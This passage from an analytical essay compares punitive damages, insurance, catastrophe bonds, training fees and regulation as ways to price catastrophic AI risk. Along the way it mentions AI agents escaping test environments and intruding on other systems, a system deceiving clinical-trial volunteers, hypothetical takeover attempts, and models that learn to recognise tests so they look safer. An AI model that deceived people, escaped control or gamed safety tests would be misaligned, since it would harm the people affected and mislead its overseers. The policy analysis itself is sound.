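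The intrusions are weak evidence about other dangers. A terrorist who secretly uses a model to make a pathogen may cause no lesser injury before the attack. A misaligned system that waits for a good opportunity would also be missing from the count, because every agent counted did something its developer noticed.

### Removing the warnings

A developer can reduce its expected punitive damages by making near misses rarer, even if it doesn't reduce the risk of catastrophe. If awards total $2 billion, reducing the expected number of cases from three to 0.1 saves the developer an expected $1.7 billion. It would save the same amount by cutting the catastrophic risk by 90% without changing the number of near misses. Phone calls to clinical-trial volunteers would cost far less than $1.7 billion.

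The developer gains most from preventing the last few near misses, when hardly any others remain to serve as a warning. Cutting the expected number from three to two saves it only about $170 million, because at least one is still likely, while cutting it from one to zero saves about $1.3 billion.

Losing those warnings can make a catastrophe more likely. Suppose a model has a hidden fault. Each year, the fault has a 60% chance of causing a visible near miss, after which the developer repairs it, and a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. If nothing else would remove the fault, it has a 1 in 61 chance of eventually causing a catastrophe. Now suppose a filter prevents 90% of the near misses but none of the catastrophes. The fault survives much longer, and the chance of a catastrophe rises to 1 in 7.

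This filter's elasticity is zero over a single year but strongly negative over the life of the fault. The numbers are invented, and they exaggerate the effect for a company that replaces its models every few months or finds faults by testing. But the Hugging Face attack led OpenAI to isolate its tests and pause some of its training. If a narrow precaution had blocked the agents only from Hugging Face, OpenAI might have kept testing them in much the same way.

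Weil accepts that developers might remove warning shots without reducing the larger risk, and that some dangers may produce no warning shots. He replies in part by giving heavy weight to the elasticity, so that the largest awards go to injuries whose prevention would also make catastrophe less likely. The nurse's phone calls would then be a poor defence if people kept suing over other deceptions by the same system. The weighting doesn't help once no eligible injuries remain, because it only affects how damages are divided among cases in which a court awards them.

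He also relies on companies responding to the liability they expect, so a statute might make developers careful enough that no court ever has to impose punitive damages. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Liability for AI Harms*, a podcast interview, he adds that courts can't announce their policies beforehand and that AI may advance too fast for them to develop rules case by case. This is a good reason to legislate early. However, a developer that has made near misses unlikely also expects fewer of them, so expected liability doesn't protect against a developer that suppresses these warnings.

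Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, worried that a very capable system would either behave well or do something terrible and get away with it. Weil replied that some systems will try to take over and fail, while others will have such narrow goals that they have no reason to avoid being caught afterwards. For example, a system running a clinical trial might aim only to finish it. He also thinks a developer can't easily build a dangerous system that is certain to produce no near misses, since a slightly different version might well produce one.

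Weil's remaining reply is compulsory insurance. A developer that underestimates the danger, or bets that no near miss will occur, would first have to persuade a more cautious insurer to cover it. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) also recommends combining compulsory insurance with wider punitive damages. This could correct a developer's overconfidence. But an insurer that pays for near misses saves money when they stop, just as the developer does, so it might be satisfied with the nurse. Insurers would also need to offer much more cover, and EconoFact reports that the largest AI companies already struggle to buy as much as they want.

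### Whether courts could set the charge

Trout argues that suitable near misses for Weil's plan may be hard to find, that courts will estimate the risk erratically, that developers will learn little from the awards, and that this use of punitive damages has no precedent and may be unconstitutional. He would rather have the government charge developers a fee based on expert surveys.

The intrusions of 2026 weaken the objection that suitable near misses will be hard to find, at least for agents that escape. The objection remains strong for pathogens.

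Estimating N is at least as hard as Trout suggests. If one expert witness puts a system's chance of causing extinction at one in a million and another at one in 10,000, their estimates of N are $80 billion and $8 trillion. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) see a more basic problem in that analysts can't list all the catastrophes whose probabilities they would need to estimate. They also describe a tendency to infer future risks only from past experience. A jury that has just heard about a deceptive clinical-trial system may overestimate the danger from deception and overlook a danger that has never hurt anyone.

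Another complication is that in almost every US state, a dead person's estate can't recover damages for the value that life had to the person who died. Relatives can sue for their own losses, but no relatives would survive human extinction. Weil notes that, read literally, the law would therefore set damages for quick and painless extinction at zero. He doubts that a court persuaded by the rest of his argument would read it that way, but he would like legislatures to change the rule.

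Weil mainly replies that every policy against AI risk relies, at least implicitly, on an estimate of how large the risk is, and that regulators have to make theirs before anything has gone wrong, while a jury can learn from a particular failure. This is a fair point about a regulator deciding whether to ban a model. But a jury has to settle on a number, and a regulator deciding whether to require isolated test environments may not need to, because isolation may be worth its cost whether N is $80 billion or $8 trillion.

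Weil also argues that jury errors do little damage if awards aren't consistently too high or too low, because developers respond to the average award. But the errors stop cancelling out once some awards exceed what a developer can pay. Suppose the correct award is $8 billion and juries are equally likely to award $1 billion or $15 billion. The average award is correct, but a developer that can pay at most $10 billion will expect to pay only $5.5 billion.

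Trout's objection about the signal is that a company may find good lawyers a less risky investment than safety measures. If $50 million of legal work reduces an expected $2 billion award by 10%, it saves $200 million. Other developers can also learn from an award that a system was dangerous, but not which precaution would have made the most difference. Courts could reduce this second problem by asking juries to state a separate estimate for each path to catastrophe. A developer would then know, for example, that most of the award against it was due to poor security.

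Older evidence gives some support to Trout's doubts about deterrence. *The Social Costs of Punitive Damages Against Corporations* (1998) compared US states that allowed punitive damages with states that did not, and found no evidence of a significant deterrent effect on outcomes such as accident rates, chemical spills and medical malpractice injuries. The comparison may miss part of the effect, since a company that sells the same product everywhere can't easily make it safer only in the states with punitive damages. The awards it studied also didn't follow a published formula that companies could use to see how to reduce them, though awards based on juries' estimates of N could be just as unpredictable.

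Another reason for doubt, Polinsky and Shavell observe, is that punitive damages against a corporation often punish its shareholders and customers instead of the employees at fault. This matters less for Weil, who wants to change the company's incentives, not punish anyone. But it would matter if managers who expect to leave before any lawsuit ignored the cost to shareholders.

### Malice and the Constitution

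Courts now require malice or recklessness for punitive damages. Weil compares recklessness to gross negligence and expects that few plaintiffs injured by AI could prove it. Repeated incidents may make recklessness easier to prove. A developer that had lost control of its agents dozens of times and kept testing them without better containment would struggle to argue that it did not know about the danger.

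Weil would drop the malice requirement, because compensatory damages can deter too little even when nobody acted maliciously. Polinsky and Shavell criticised the law's emphasis on reprehensible conduct in 1998, but courts have kept it. Weil told AXRP that courts are unlikely to follow his advice either. He also expects them to be reluctant to impose strict liability without a statute. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, likewise told Axios that courts probably won't do so if they regard AI as socially useful.

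State legislatures can change both rules, but the US Constitution's guarantee of due process would still limit punitive damages. Three Supreme Court decisions are especially relevant.

In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), the US Supreme Court struck down a $2 million punitive award to a man who had lost $4,000 because his new car had been repainted without his knowledge. It told courts to consider how reprehensible the conduct was, how the award compares with the plaintiff's actual or potential harm, and what civil penalties the law sets for similar conduct. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), it rejected $145 million in punitive damages on top of $1 million in compensation, and said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional.

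In Weil's clinical-trial example, the punitive award is 200 times the compensation. If a court allowed only nine times, each participant would receive $900,000 in punitive damages, for a total of $90 million, or 4.5% of the $2 billion the developer ought to pay.

*Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) may be a greater obstacle. The Court held that a jury can't use punitive damages to punish a defendant directly for harming people outside the lawsuit, though it may consider the danger to them when judging how reprehensible the conduct was. The ratio can include potential harm, but only to the plaintiff, and nearly all of N is potential harm to other people. For example, if a system carried a one-in-a-million risk of extinction, a plaintiff's share of the $80 billion would be $10.

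Weil replies that some precedents support awards many times larger than the compensation. He also thinks a statute could meet the Court's concern that defendants should have fair warning of a penalty. Sharkey (2013) gives him some support in *Economic Analysis of Punitive Damages*, writing that the Supreme Court has all but rejected economic deterrence in favour of retribution, but that states keep some freedom to choose deterrence as their goal. A clear statute would give developers fair warning, but it's less obvious how it would satisfy *Williams*, which also rests on the defendant's right to answer the claims of the people it supposedly harmed.

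A legislature could try to avoid these limits by having the state collect most of the money. Weil has suggested that plaintiffs need not receive all the punitive damages. A separate civil penalty for creating catastrophic risk would not be a private plaintiff's award, so it would not have to be a small multiple of one person's injury, and the state could impose it after a near miss that hurt nobody. A developer could still challenge the amount, because the Constitution forbids excessive fines.

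Such a law would be politically unusual. Weil told AXRP that legislatures that change tort law almost always make it harder to sue, and that many state legislators he talks to are afraid of opposing the technology industry. He has worked on bills in Rhode Island and New York that would make a developer strictly liable when its model does something that would be a tort if a person did it and that no user or intermediary intended or could have foreseen. As The Cognitive Revolution describes them, those bills cover who is liable, not punitive damages for catastrophic risk. Weil thinks broader changes could become possible if legislators were already considering a ban or a pause, since making companies pay for risk is less drastic.

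### Hanson's simpler formula

The economist Robin Hanson proposed a similar scheme before Weil did. In *Foom Liability*, he considers an AI system that improves itself very rapidly (a "foom"), hides its changing aims from its owners and then kills everyone. Because this scenario requires so many things to happen together, he thinks there should be many near misses for each catastrophe. The system might fail to hide its plans, for example, or fail to take control. Hanson would impose strict liability for these near misses, require insurance and set total damages by a fixed rule:

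D = (M + H) × F^n

H is the harm to the victims. Legislators would choose M, a sum of money, and F, a number greater than 1. The exponent n (Hanson's N) counts how many of eight conditions contributed to the harm: the system improved itself, acted as an agent, had a wide range of tasks, intentionally deceived people, changed its values greatly, fought its owners for control, and stole other people's property, and its owners monitored it negligently.

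Suppose legislators set M at $1 million and F at 3, and the clinical trial causes $10 million of harm. If a jury finds that the system acted as an agent, that it deceived people intentionally and that its monitors were negligent, n is 3 and damages are $11 million × 27, or $297 million. If the owners had monitored the system properly, n would be 2 and damages would fall to $99 million. The rule directly rewards better monitoring, and nobody has to estimate the chance of extinction.

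Hanson's rule also rewards precautions that do nothing about catastrophic risk. Halving the participants' harm would reduce damages from $297 million to $162 million under this rule, but would leave punitive damages unchanged under Weil's formula. A developer would therefore have more reason to begin with the nurse under Hanson's rule.

Weil objects that the rule gives every condition equal weight for no clear reason and that many of the conditions are matters of degree. Hanson wanted to limit the discretion of judges and juries, but in this example each disputed condition would triple the damages if the jury found that it applied. If the jury also decided that the system had a wide range of tasks, the damages would rise to $891 million. Still, jurors can probably judge whether a company neglected its monitoring more reliably than they can choose between probabilities of one in a million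 and one in 10,000. Weil told AXRP that a rule whose inputs are easier to estimate could be very useful, and that a legislature could enact it if the rule approximated the real risk well enough.

Hanson's rule would work better than Weil's for tiny injuries such as the lost place in the fitness class. With the same values of M and F, and if two conditions are met, the developer would owe about $9 million, which is far more than $30 but far less than all of N. M keeps damages from shrinking to almost nothing when the harm does.

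Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known proponent of the view that advanced AI will probably kill everyone, commented that he "could see it actually helping" if countries enforced it worldwide. A response to Hanson, also titled *Foom Liability*, is more cautious. It roughly estimates that liability would provide a tenth of the ideal incentive and that such an insurance requirement has a 5% chance of producing an important safety benefit. According to the response, liability is most likely to help with companies that are overconfident about safety but would still react to penalties for medium-sized accidents.

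It also describes a hypothetical AI system that gains apparent control of several nuclear arsenals before its operators shut it down, without clear harm to any innocent person. The response suggests a penalty of around $10 billion, give or take a factor of ten. Neither Weil's formula nor Hanson's would easily produce such a penalty, because a tort claim needs an injured plaintiff.

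## Insurance, catastrophe bonds and fees priced on catastrophic risk

A court can award punitive damages only after something has gone wrong and someone has sued, but a company pays an insurance premium every year. If the premium rose with the risk of catastrophe, a developer would have a reason to reduce that risk before any near miss, and would gain nothing by keeping near misses out of court. Most of the insurance that AI companies can buy today is instead priced on ordinary claims or the size of the business.

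### Cover for AI in 2026

Many businesses have insurance for AI by default, because their general policies predate the technology and don't mention it. Insurers call this silent cover, and many are preparing to remove it. According to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, more than 60 US insurance groups have filed to exclude AI from some of their policies, and state regulators have approved over 80% of such requests. Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent checks on AI systems, sponsored the paper, which recommends such checks.

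Some of the exclusions are very broad. The insurer W. R. Berkley proposed to refuse any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a defendant could lose its cover merely because the plaintiff mentioned AI. In July 2026 the organisation that drafts standard policy wording for US insurers confirmed that it was writing exclusions for AI agents too. Not every insurer with permission to exclude AI will do so, and AIG says it has no current plans to.

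AI developers can't buy nearly as much cover as they might need. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million in cover for emerging AI risks, which is 3% of the $10 billion that Weil gave as the usual ceiling for insurance policies. Specialist AI insurers offer at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. Anthropic's copyright settlement was at least 30 times those limits, and the company is paying it from its own funds.

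Sharkey and Abraham (2025), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, think that worries about a shortage of AI insurance will prove exaggerated. Many AI claims are already covered by policies that don't mention AI, which is known as silent cover. They expect explicit AI cover to grow as cyber insurance did, from a few small policies to a US market worth $16.5 billion a year. They may well be right, but a large market for ordinary claims would not necessarily give developers a reason to prevent catastrophes.

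### Why ordinary cover rewards the filter

Suppose the developer in the earlier example buys a policy that pays up to $300 million a year, and its $1 billion of expected uninsurable harm comes from a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a $10 trillion disaster. The developer's models cause $100 million of compensable harm a year.

An insurer that priced this policy to cover only its expected payouts, not its own costs or profit, would charge about $100 million for the ordinary claims. It would add at most $30,000 for the disaster, because it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of paying out $300 million. The table shows how much each precaution would lower the premium if the developer bought only that one.

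| Measure | Yearly cost | Saving on ordinary claims | Saving on the disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output filter | $5m | $50m | $300 |
| Better alignment training | $30m | $50m | $7,500 |
| Containment and security | $40m | $2m | $9,000 |

A perfectly accurate premium would therefore lead the developer to buy the filter and nothing else, just as the threat of lawsuits did. The insurer has no more reason than the developer to care whether the disaster costs $1 trillion or $10 trillion. In practice, the insurer would probably exclude the disaster, since $30,000 would not pay for the experts needed to study it.

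### What cyber insurance suggests

In practice, insurers may not lower premiums even for companies that use the filter. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) bases this warning on more than two decades of cyber insurance, which covers losses from data breaches and other attacks on computers. Companies rarely had to report attacks, so insurers had little data, and attackers kept changing their methods. A surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, and they doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

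Insurers also struggled to tell careful customers from careless ones. They relied on long questionnaires, which often missed important details of how a company had set up its safeguards. More thorough inspections might have driven customers to competitors. Insurers therefore based most premiums on a company's revenue or industry, so a company that spent more on security often paid no less.

According to Schwarcz and Wolff, insurers in this position tend to reduce their customers' liability without reducing the risk. The lawyers they send after an attack sometimes don't want anyone to record which safeguards were in place, because plaintiffs could use that record as evidence. Without it, the insurer can't learn which safeguards work. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI to be harder still, because experts agree even less about how to make it safe, and the victim of an AI-assisted attack may never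 find out that AI was involved.

In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) replies that insurers can do better if governments help. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that provides AI insurance and could profit from a larger market. He states that he finished the research before joining and that the company did not fund it.

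He accepts that insurers sometimes reduce liability instead of risk. He proposes making developers strictly liable for certain catastrophes and requiring more disclosure, so that lawyers have less to argue about. He also thinks cyber insurance has improved. Insurers now scan customers' systems continuously and have agreed to require certain protections, such as a second proof of identity at login. An AI insurer could similarly attack a customer's model to look for weaknesses, which is much cheaper than stress-testing a nuclear reactor.

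Trout thinks even crude premiums would do some good, because a company that does more business pays more and so has a reason to expand more slowly. This argument applies to chatbots but not to experimental models, because a premium based on revenue would not change if a developer ran dangerous tests on a model it had never sold. The intrusions of 2026 began in such tests.

### The nuclear evidence

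Trout's best example is nuclear power. In the 1970s, insurers with very little data estimated that a serious incident would happen about once every 400 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). The latest government report at the time estimated one every 20,000. In a country with 100 reactors, that is the difference between an incident every four years and one every 200 years. Trout reports that only the insurers' estimate was within the right order of magnitude.

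This is encouraging, because AI insurers also face a new technology with hardly any accidents. But Trout compares the two estimates without defining a serious incident, and a broad definition would favour the insurers' higher figure. An insurer also has a reason to err on the high side, since it loses more by charging too little than too much. That bias would be useful for AI, but it wouldn't show that insurers can estimate the risk accurately.

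Insurers have also been badly wrong. According to Trout's own review of how they price catastrophes, they did fairly well with dangers they knew about, even very uncertain ones, but were unprepared for the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the business closures of the pandemic. He recommends exercises in which insurers work through possible disasters, so that they are at least aware of each danger.

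A good risk estimate makes a reactor safer only if someone acts on it, and nuclear insurers do act on theirs. American Nuclear Insurers, a group with a monopoly on part of the compulsory cover, employs nuclear engineers to inspect plants and adjusts premiums according to what they find. Another insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, is a mutual, owned by its policyholders. Trout notes that its members must also join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that does its own inspections. When one utility ignored the institute's warnings, the institute passed them to the utility's board and the federal regulator, and the utility's chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

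Trout reports that critical safety incidents at US plants have fallen by more than 90% and gives insurers much of the credit. A federal regulator was inspecting the same plants, so the insurers' contribution is hard to determine. He also credits insurers with helping to halve workplace injury rates between 1926 and 1945, but those injuries came mostly from the frequent accidents that Heinrich studied, and preventing such accidents may do little to prevent disasters.

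### Customers and strangers

Trout expects insurance to achieve more when the victims are strangers to the company than when they are its customers. Market pressure already protects customers to some extent, which leaves less for an insurer to correct. People who live near a chemical plant, for example, usually buy nothing from it, so they can't put pressure on it by taking their business elsewhere.

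Trout's AI examples follow the same division between customers, such as a user who takes a chatbot's bad advice, and strangers, such as the victims of a model that escapes during testing and commits crimes on other people's computers. The size of the harm also matters, because young companies with confident founders tend to neglect rare disasters, whereas regulators require insurers to hold enough money to survive them.

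The studies of pollution insurance that Trout cites give this some support. Insurance for frequent, minor pollution did little good and sometimes seemed to make companies more careless, but insurance for severe accidents, such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks, seemed to reduce such accidents.

The argument is weaker where customers cannot judge the danger. A parent, for example, can't easily tell how a chatbot will respond to a depressed teenager after three weeks of conversation. An insurer that tested chatbots and published the results could help such customers, as car insurers did by paying for crash tests. But the insurer would still be preventing ordinary injuries, which developers already have several reasons to prevent.

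### A mandate limited to catastrophes

For these reasons Trout wants a law that makes a few leading developers insure only against catastrophes. Each would need at least about $2 billion of cover for named dangers, including those that insurers usually avoid, such as biological weapons or the failure of critical infrastructure. He argues that a broader law, covering many companies and small harms with limits of around $100 million, would achieve little because insurers would sell cheap policies and learn the risk from claims. They can do that for bad medical advice, but not for a disaster that has never happened.

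He would also bar pure captives, which are insurers owned by the only company they insure. That company in effect pays premiums to itself and faces no independent check. Google and Microsoft already use captives for some of their risks, and CSIS reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have considered them.

Finding someone else to sell the cover is difficult. Insurers told Trout they might offer a few hundred million dollars at a yearly price of 6% to 10% of the limit, but he expects hardly anyone would offer much more than $500 million. He would therefore encourage the developers to form a mutual insurer. If they refused, the government could compel insurers to provide the cover jointly, at a higher price.

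At rates of 6% to 10%, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year. Suppose the insurer cut the premium by 30% for containment, matching the reduction in uninsurable harm in the example. Containment would then cost the developer $40 million a year and save it $36 million to $60 million, up from $2 million under ordinary cover, so the developer would probably buy it. The filter would reduce the premium by about 1%, or at most $2 million, which is less than the filter costs. The developer would still buy the filter to avoid lawsuits, but would probably buy containment as well.

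This result depends on a high premium as well as good inspections. A mutual is a non-profit that returns its surplus to its members, which Trout counts as an advantage because it makes cover cheaper. But if the mutual returned half of each premium regardless of safety, containment would save the developer only $18 million to $30 million, which is too little for the developer to buy containment. To preserve the incentive, the mutual would have to give larger refunds to safer members.

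Because its payout is limited to $2 billion, the mutual pays the same amount whether a disaster costs $2 billion or $10 trillion. It therefore has good reason to make escapes less likely but, as in the earlier lifeboat problem, little reason to pay for measures that only stop a $2 billion disaster from growing. Trout points out that regulators can require insurers to study rare dangers, but regulators would also have to require measures that limit a disaster's size.

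Nuclear utilities mostly served separate regions, so one lost little by telling another how to run a reactor more safely, but OpenAI, Google and Anthropic compete for the same customers and may not want each other's engineers inspecting their laboratories. As members of the insurer, they might also agree on low premiums for everyone. Trout would require the insurer to have a strong financial rating, which would make it harder to charge too little, although the rating agency would have to judge for itself how dangerous AI is.

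A July 2026 report by 37 co-authors, including people from Trout's company, Anthropic and OpenAI, outlines a larger scheme. As CSIS describes it, private insurance would cover roughly the first $500 million of losses, an industry fund would cover losses into the low tens of billions, and the government would pay for anything above that. If five developers shared a $20 billion loss equally, each would owe $4 billion for a disaster that only one of them had caused, so they would have a strong reason to watch each other. The government would need to charge for its share according to risk, or it would be subsidising the disasters too big for the industry to pay for.

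### Catastrophe bonds

Insurers already use investors' money to cover hurricanes and earthquakes. In *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, Reti and Weil (2026) propose that AI developers do the same for extreme AI risks. Reti runs a start-up that measures AI risk.

Investors would buy a catastrophe bond from a company set up for the purpose, which would keep their money in safe assets as collateral. The developer would pay them a yearly return, called a coupon. If a defined catastrophe occurred, the collateral would go towards the losses and the investors would lose some or all of their money. Because the collateral is already set aside, the developer's bankruptcy would not prevent the payout.

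The contract must state what counts as a catastrophe, and Reti and Weil discuss three kinds of trigger. A court judgment would be accurate but slow. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources without permission, would be faster but harder to define. Using total AI losses across the industry would avoid arguments about who was responsible, but careful developers would share the cost of other companies' failures. Reti and Weil suggest combining the first two: the money would move into a holding account after a technical failure, and a court would later decide whether to release it. A measurable trigger alone could lead to a payment after an AI escape that hurt nobody, which neither a lawsuit nor an ordinary policy would do, but adding the court removes much of that advantage.

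To set the price, Reti and Weil assume that investors would lose an average of 2% of their money a year. The developer would pay investors a coupon that covers this expected loss, plus four to six times as much again for accepting an uncertain risk. The coupon would therefore be between 2% + (4 × 2%) = 10% and 2% + (6 × 2%) = 14%. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, their combined $50 million would support about $350 million of cover at 14% or $500 million at 10%.

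That is small compared with the losses at issue. Trout estimates that the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017 cost roughly $10 billion worldwide and the faulty CrowdStrike software update of 2024 cost some tens of billions. Even $500 million would have covered only 5% of the damage from NotPetya and 0.4% of the damage from Hurricane Katrina. Reti and Weil think the market could grow to $3 billion to $5 billion within years, which would still cover at most half the damage from another NotPetya.

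The bonds could improve safety without covering much of the loss if the coupon depended strongly enough on each developer's conduct. Reti and Weil would add a surcharge based on a Catastrophic Risk Index, a safety score drawn from independent audits and tests. Suppose a developer with a good score paid 10% and one with a bad score paid 14%. A developer with $100 million of cover would save $4 million a year by moving from the bad score to the good one, a tenth of what containment costs in the example. It would need $1 billion of cover to save as much as containment costs. Five developers with that much cover each would make up the entire $5 billion market that Reti and Weil hope for.

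### Whether developers could game the index

The index could also reward developers for choosing the cheapest measure. If it were a simple average of ten scores, including one for self-harm and one for containment, a developer could gain as many points from a $5 million filter as from $40 million of containment. It would buy the filter, and its coupon would fall almost as much as if it had reduced the risk of catastrophe. The index should therefore leave out ordinary injuries. It could also combine the remaining scores in a way that penalises neglect of any one risk, such as the geometric mean that Chen and colleagues used to judge automated repairs.

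A developer could also improve its test results without improving its model. In the earlier example, a model that had only learned to recognise tests appeared to commit far fewer covert actions. An index based on those tests would reward the developer even though the model was as dangerous as before. Assessors could reduce the problem by keeping their tests secret and changing them often. They could also inspect containment directly, because training a model can't make a network restriction look stronger than it is.

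Reti and Weil compare the index to a credit rating. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid rating agencies to assess their mortgage bonds, and the agencies rated many of them far too highly. AI developers should not be able to choose or pay their own assessors in the same way. Investors would have some protection against inflated scores, because they would lose money in a catastrophe and could demand a higher coupon. But a bond with an expected loss of 2% a year that paid out either in full or not at all would pay out about once in 50 years, so investors could trust a bad index for decades before they lost anything.

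Reti and Weil add that a lack of buyers for the bonds at a plausible price would suggest that AI is more dangerous than developers or regulators had assumed. It might also mean that investors found the trigger too vague, or that they already owned too many technology shares, which would probably lose value at the same time as the bonds.

### A government fee for each training run

A 2024 proposal by Trout would require developers to pay the government a fee before each large training run, to cover disasters too large for any insurer. In return, the government would promise to cover the losses if the model caused such a disaster. The fee would equal the expected harm, so a 1 in 100,000 chance of a $10 trillion disaster would mean a fee of $100 million.

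A government agency would decide how bad each disaster would be, and a regular survey of experts would estimate how likely it was. Because nobody can wait for a catastrophe to find out which experts were right, Trout would reward them using the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method the psychologist Dražen Prelec published in 2004. Each expert answers the question and predicts how the others will answer. Experts earn more for answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted.

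Suppose the survey asks whether a type of model has more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster. The experts all predict that 20% will say yes, but 30% do. Prelec's method scores an answer by the logarithm of its actual share divided by its predicted share. A yes scores ln(30 ÷ 20), or about 0.41, and a no scores ln(70 ÷ 80), or about −0.13. People tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think, so those who hold a view expect it to be more common than others do. An expert who wants the highest score should therefore answer honestly, as long as most of the others do too.

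Developers know the most about their own models, but they also have the most to gain from a low estimate. Trout would include them in the survey but have independent experts greatly outnumber them. He would either pay developers more for honest answers than they could save on the fee by understating the risk, or ignore a developer's answers when setting that developer's fee. Under the second option, a developer could still exaggerate the danger of a rival's model to raise the rival's fee. Because the survey rewards honest answers rather than accurate ones, it also can't correct a mistake that most experts share.

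The fee would encourage containment only if containment lowered it. Trout criticises the fees the US government used to charge nuclear operators because they depended on a plant's maximum power, so an operator could not reduce them by running the plant more safely. He recommends basing his own fee on effective compute, the amount of calculation used in training, adjusted for the efficiency of the method. If nothing else counted, careful and careless developers would pay the same for models of the same size, and could reduce the fee only by training smaller models. That might reduce catastrophic risk, but the fee would give developers no reason to buy containment. Trout also mentions individual fees, which would have to reward particular precautions for the scheme to encourage containment. With an accurate individual fee, containment would save the developer in the example $300 million a year,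 as it would under accurate punitive damages, but the fee could be charged before any near miss.

The government would spend part of the money on safety research. Developers would choose which projects to support, and the government would add to their contributions using a formula called quadratic financing. A project's total funding is found by adding the square roots of the contributions and squaring the sum. If four developers each give $1 million, the project receives (1 + 1 + 1 + 1)² = $16 million, of which the government pays $12 million. If one developer gives $4 million, the project receives (√4)² = $4 million and the government adds nothing.

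This formula rewards research that benefits the whole industry, whether or not it concerns catastrophes. Four developers might all want a better way to detect self-harm, and the formula would multiply their contributions as much as it would for research on catastrophes. Trout thinks the projects would need little vetting, because developers would want research that lowers their fees. But developers also want research that helps them avoid lawsuits, so the government should fund only research on the disasters in its survey.

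### Extinction

A payout would be useless after human extinction, so a financial instrument can discourage developers from risking extinction only by charging them beforehand. Ordinary insurers have no reason to charge for this risk, and neither does Trout's mutual, although the precautions it requires against a $2 billion escape might also make extinction less likely.

Reti and Weil claim that their bonds would reduce the risk of extinction, and a good safety index might do so. But investors would not ask for a higher coupon for the risk of extinction itself, since if everyone died they would be no worse off for having bought the bond. The index would have to include that risk deliberately, and the developer would have to pay the surcharge even though it bought no additional cover.

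Trout's fee is the only one of these instruments that can charge directly for the risk of extinction. The fee for a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, calculated earlier at $80 billion, would probably stop a developer from training the model at all. But the promise to cover losses is worthless in an extinction, so the fee would work only as a tax on risk. The government would also lose no money by setting the fee too low, so voters would have to insist on the right price for a disaster that none of them had seen.

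## Safety rules, audits and disclosure

Fees, premiums and punitive damages all require someone to put a price on a catastrophe. A government can instead order developers to take a particular precaution. If the law allowed developers to run dangerous tests only on isolated computers, the developer in the earlier example would have to buy containment, even though it costs $40 million a year and saves at most $2 million in damages. But officials would first have to know that containment was worth requiring.

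### What a regulator has to know

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983) compares liability with regulation by considering who knows more about the risk, whether a company could pay for the harm, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run. For AI catastrophes, doubts about payment and lawsuits favour regulation, but developers know more about their models than officials do, which favours liability.

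Liability also tends to cost less to enforce than regulation, because a regulator has to check a company's precautions whether or not anything goes wrong, while a court examines them only after an accident. Shavell (2012) develops this argument in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*. The saving matters less for frontier AI, because there are few developers to inspect and their precautions need to be checked before a catastrophe happens.

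*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) sets out the trade-off. As in the model described earlier, a company with assets y spends x on care and has a probability p(x) of doing harm h, but here victims sue only with probability q. Under liability, the company minimises x + p(x) × q × min(h, y), where min(h, y) is the smaller of the harm and the assets. Its limited assets already weaken its reason to take care, and the chance of escaping a lawsuit weakens it further.

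The regulator in this model doesn't know how much harm each company could do. It sets one standard, s, for all of them, and chooses s to minimise s + p(s) × E(h), where E(h) is the average harm. This standard is too strict for the safer companies and too lax for the riskier ones.

Suppose two developers each have a yearly chance of disaster equal to 1% divided by their own safety spending in millions of dollars. A disaster at the safer developer would do $10 billion of harm, and one at the riskier developer would do $490 billion. Each can pay at most $10 billion.

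| Policy | Safer developer spends | Riskier developer spends | Safety spending plus expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability alone | $10m | $10m | $520m |
| One standard for both | $50m | $50m | $200m |
| Perfect knowledge | $10m | $70m | $160m |

The uniform standard wastes money on the safer developer but still does far better than liability. But if the regulator wrongly believed the average harm was $10 billion, it would require only $10 million of spending, which both developers would choose anyway.

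Shavell recommends using liability and regulation together in most cases. If the riskier developer could pay $360 billion, the threat of damages would make it spend $60 million. The regulator could then lower the standard to $10 million to spare the safer developer, which would cut the total cost to about $162 million. But when companies can pay only a small part of the harm, as in the table, adding liability to the standard achieves nothing.

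The regulator in this model knows the average harm and how much each dollar of care reduces the risk. Real AI regulators know less, so they often impose vague duties. Kathy Hochul, the governor of New York, complained that her state's first AI safety bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Officials can more confidently require precautions that don't depend on understanding an AI model, such as isolating tests or keeping records that agents can't alter.

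### Laws aimed at catastrophic risk

Three US states and the European Union now have laws that single out the most powerful models.

| Law | Whom it covers | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models that took more than 10^26 operations to train; most duties apply only above $500m of yearly revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework; report critical incidents | $1m per violation | In force since January 2026 |
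| New York's RAISE Act | The same | Much the same, with faster incident reports | $1m, then $3m for each later violation | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Much the same, plus a yearly independent audit | $1m, then $3m for each later violation | Takes effect in January 2027; audits start in 2028 |
| EU AI Act, rules on systemic risk | Models above 10^25 operations, unless the developer shows that they pose no such risk | Assess and reduce systemic risks; secure the model; report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher | Duties began in August 2025; the timetable allowed fines from August 2026 |

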